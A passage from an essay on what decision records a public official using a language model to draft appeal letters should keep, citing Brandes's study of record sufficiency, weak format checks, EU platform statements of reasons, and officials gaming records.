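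The independent researcher Brandes (2026) proposes what such a log should contain in *Record Sufficiency*. For Brandes, a record is sufficient if it is true and if someone who has only the record and the documents it refers to could explain the decision, see its limits, work through it again and challenge it. The decision-maker should make the record at the time of the decision, because a reader cannot tell an accurate later account from a rationalisation.

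Software can check very little of this. Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three invented records, each with a single defect. A standard format check rejected every version that lacked a compulsory field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the route of challenge were all blank. A false record passed even the stricter checks that Brandes devised.

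Compulsory forms already in use show a similar weakness. EU law requires online platforms to give reasons when they remove a user's post, and to file the reasons in a public database. Brandes drew statements from 25 platforms, and in 18 of them no free text explained why the post broke the rule. The count is rough, because a language model did the coding and Brandes checked it. But it suggests that a box marked "verified by a human" would become a formality after a few thousand appeals.

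For the official's letter, a record that somebody could test would need at least these items:

- her own view of the appeal and her ground for it, with a time before she opened any draft;
- her request to the model and the documents it had, beside a list of everything in the file;
- the draft as the model wrote it and the letter as she sent it;
- what she checked, and against which page.

In case A the first note would match the letter. In case B the note would give a result with no ground, and the request would show where the ground came from. In case C the list of documents would show that nobody uploaded the job centre's letter. Case D would have no note and no checks, unless she invented them. If she chose to see the proposal first, as the law lets her, there would be no first note, and a reviewer would have to rely on the rest of the record. Writing a note takes a minute and might improve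 the decision, since the students who had to justify accepting a suggestion accepted fewer flawed ones.

The items she does not write herself are better evidence than the others. Brandes cites work showing that a log kept only by the person under audit cannot prove that nothing is missing. The software can record when she opened each document, and she cannot easily alter that record. Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners, which found that record-keeping changed how organisations behave. Most who noticed a change thought it was for the better, but some described colleagues adjusting the content or timing of records, or falsifying them.

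This matters most in Case E. An official who writes "evasive, did not believe him" in her first note, then sends a letter giving a date as the reason, leaves a contradiction on file. Once she knows that someone might compare the two, she may write "evidence insufficient" in the note instead, which fits either ground. An office could reduce this temptation by letting her put the real ground in the letter. If the rules allow her to judge whether a claimant is truthful, disbelief is a lawful reason, provided she says what made her doubt him. The claimant could then respond, perhaps by explaining why he hesitated.
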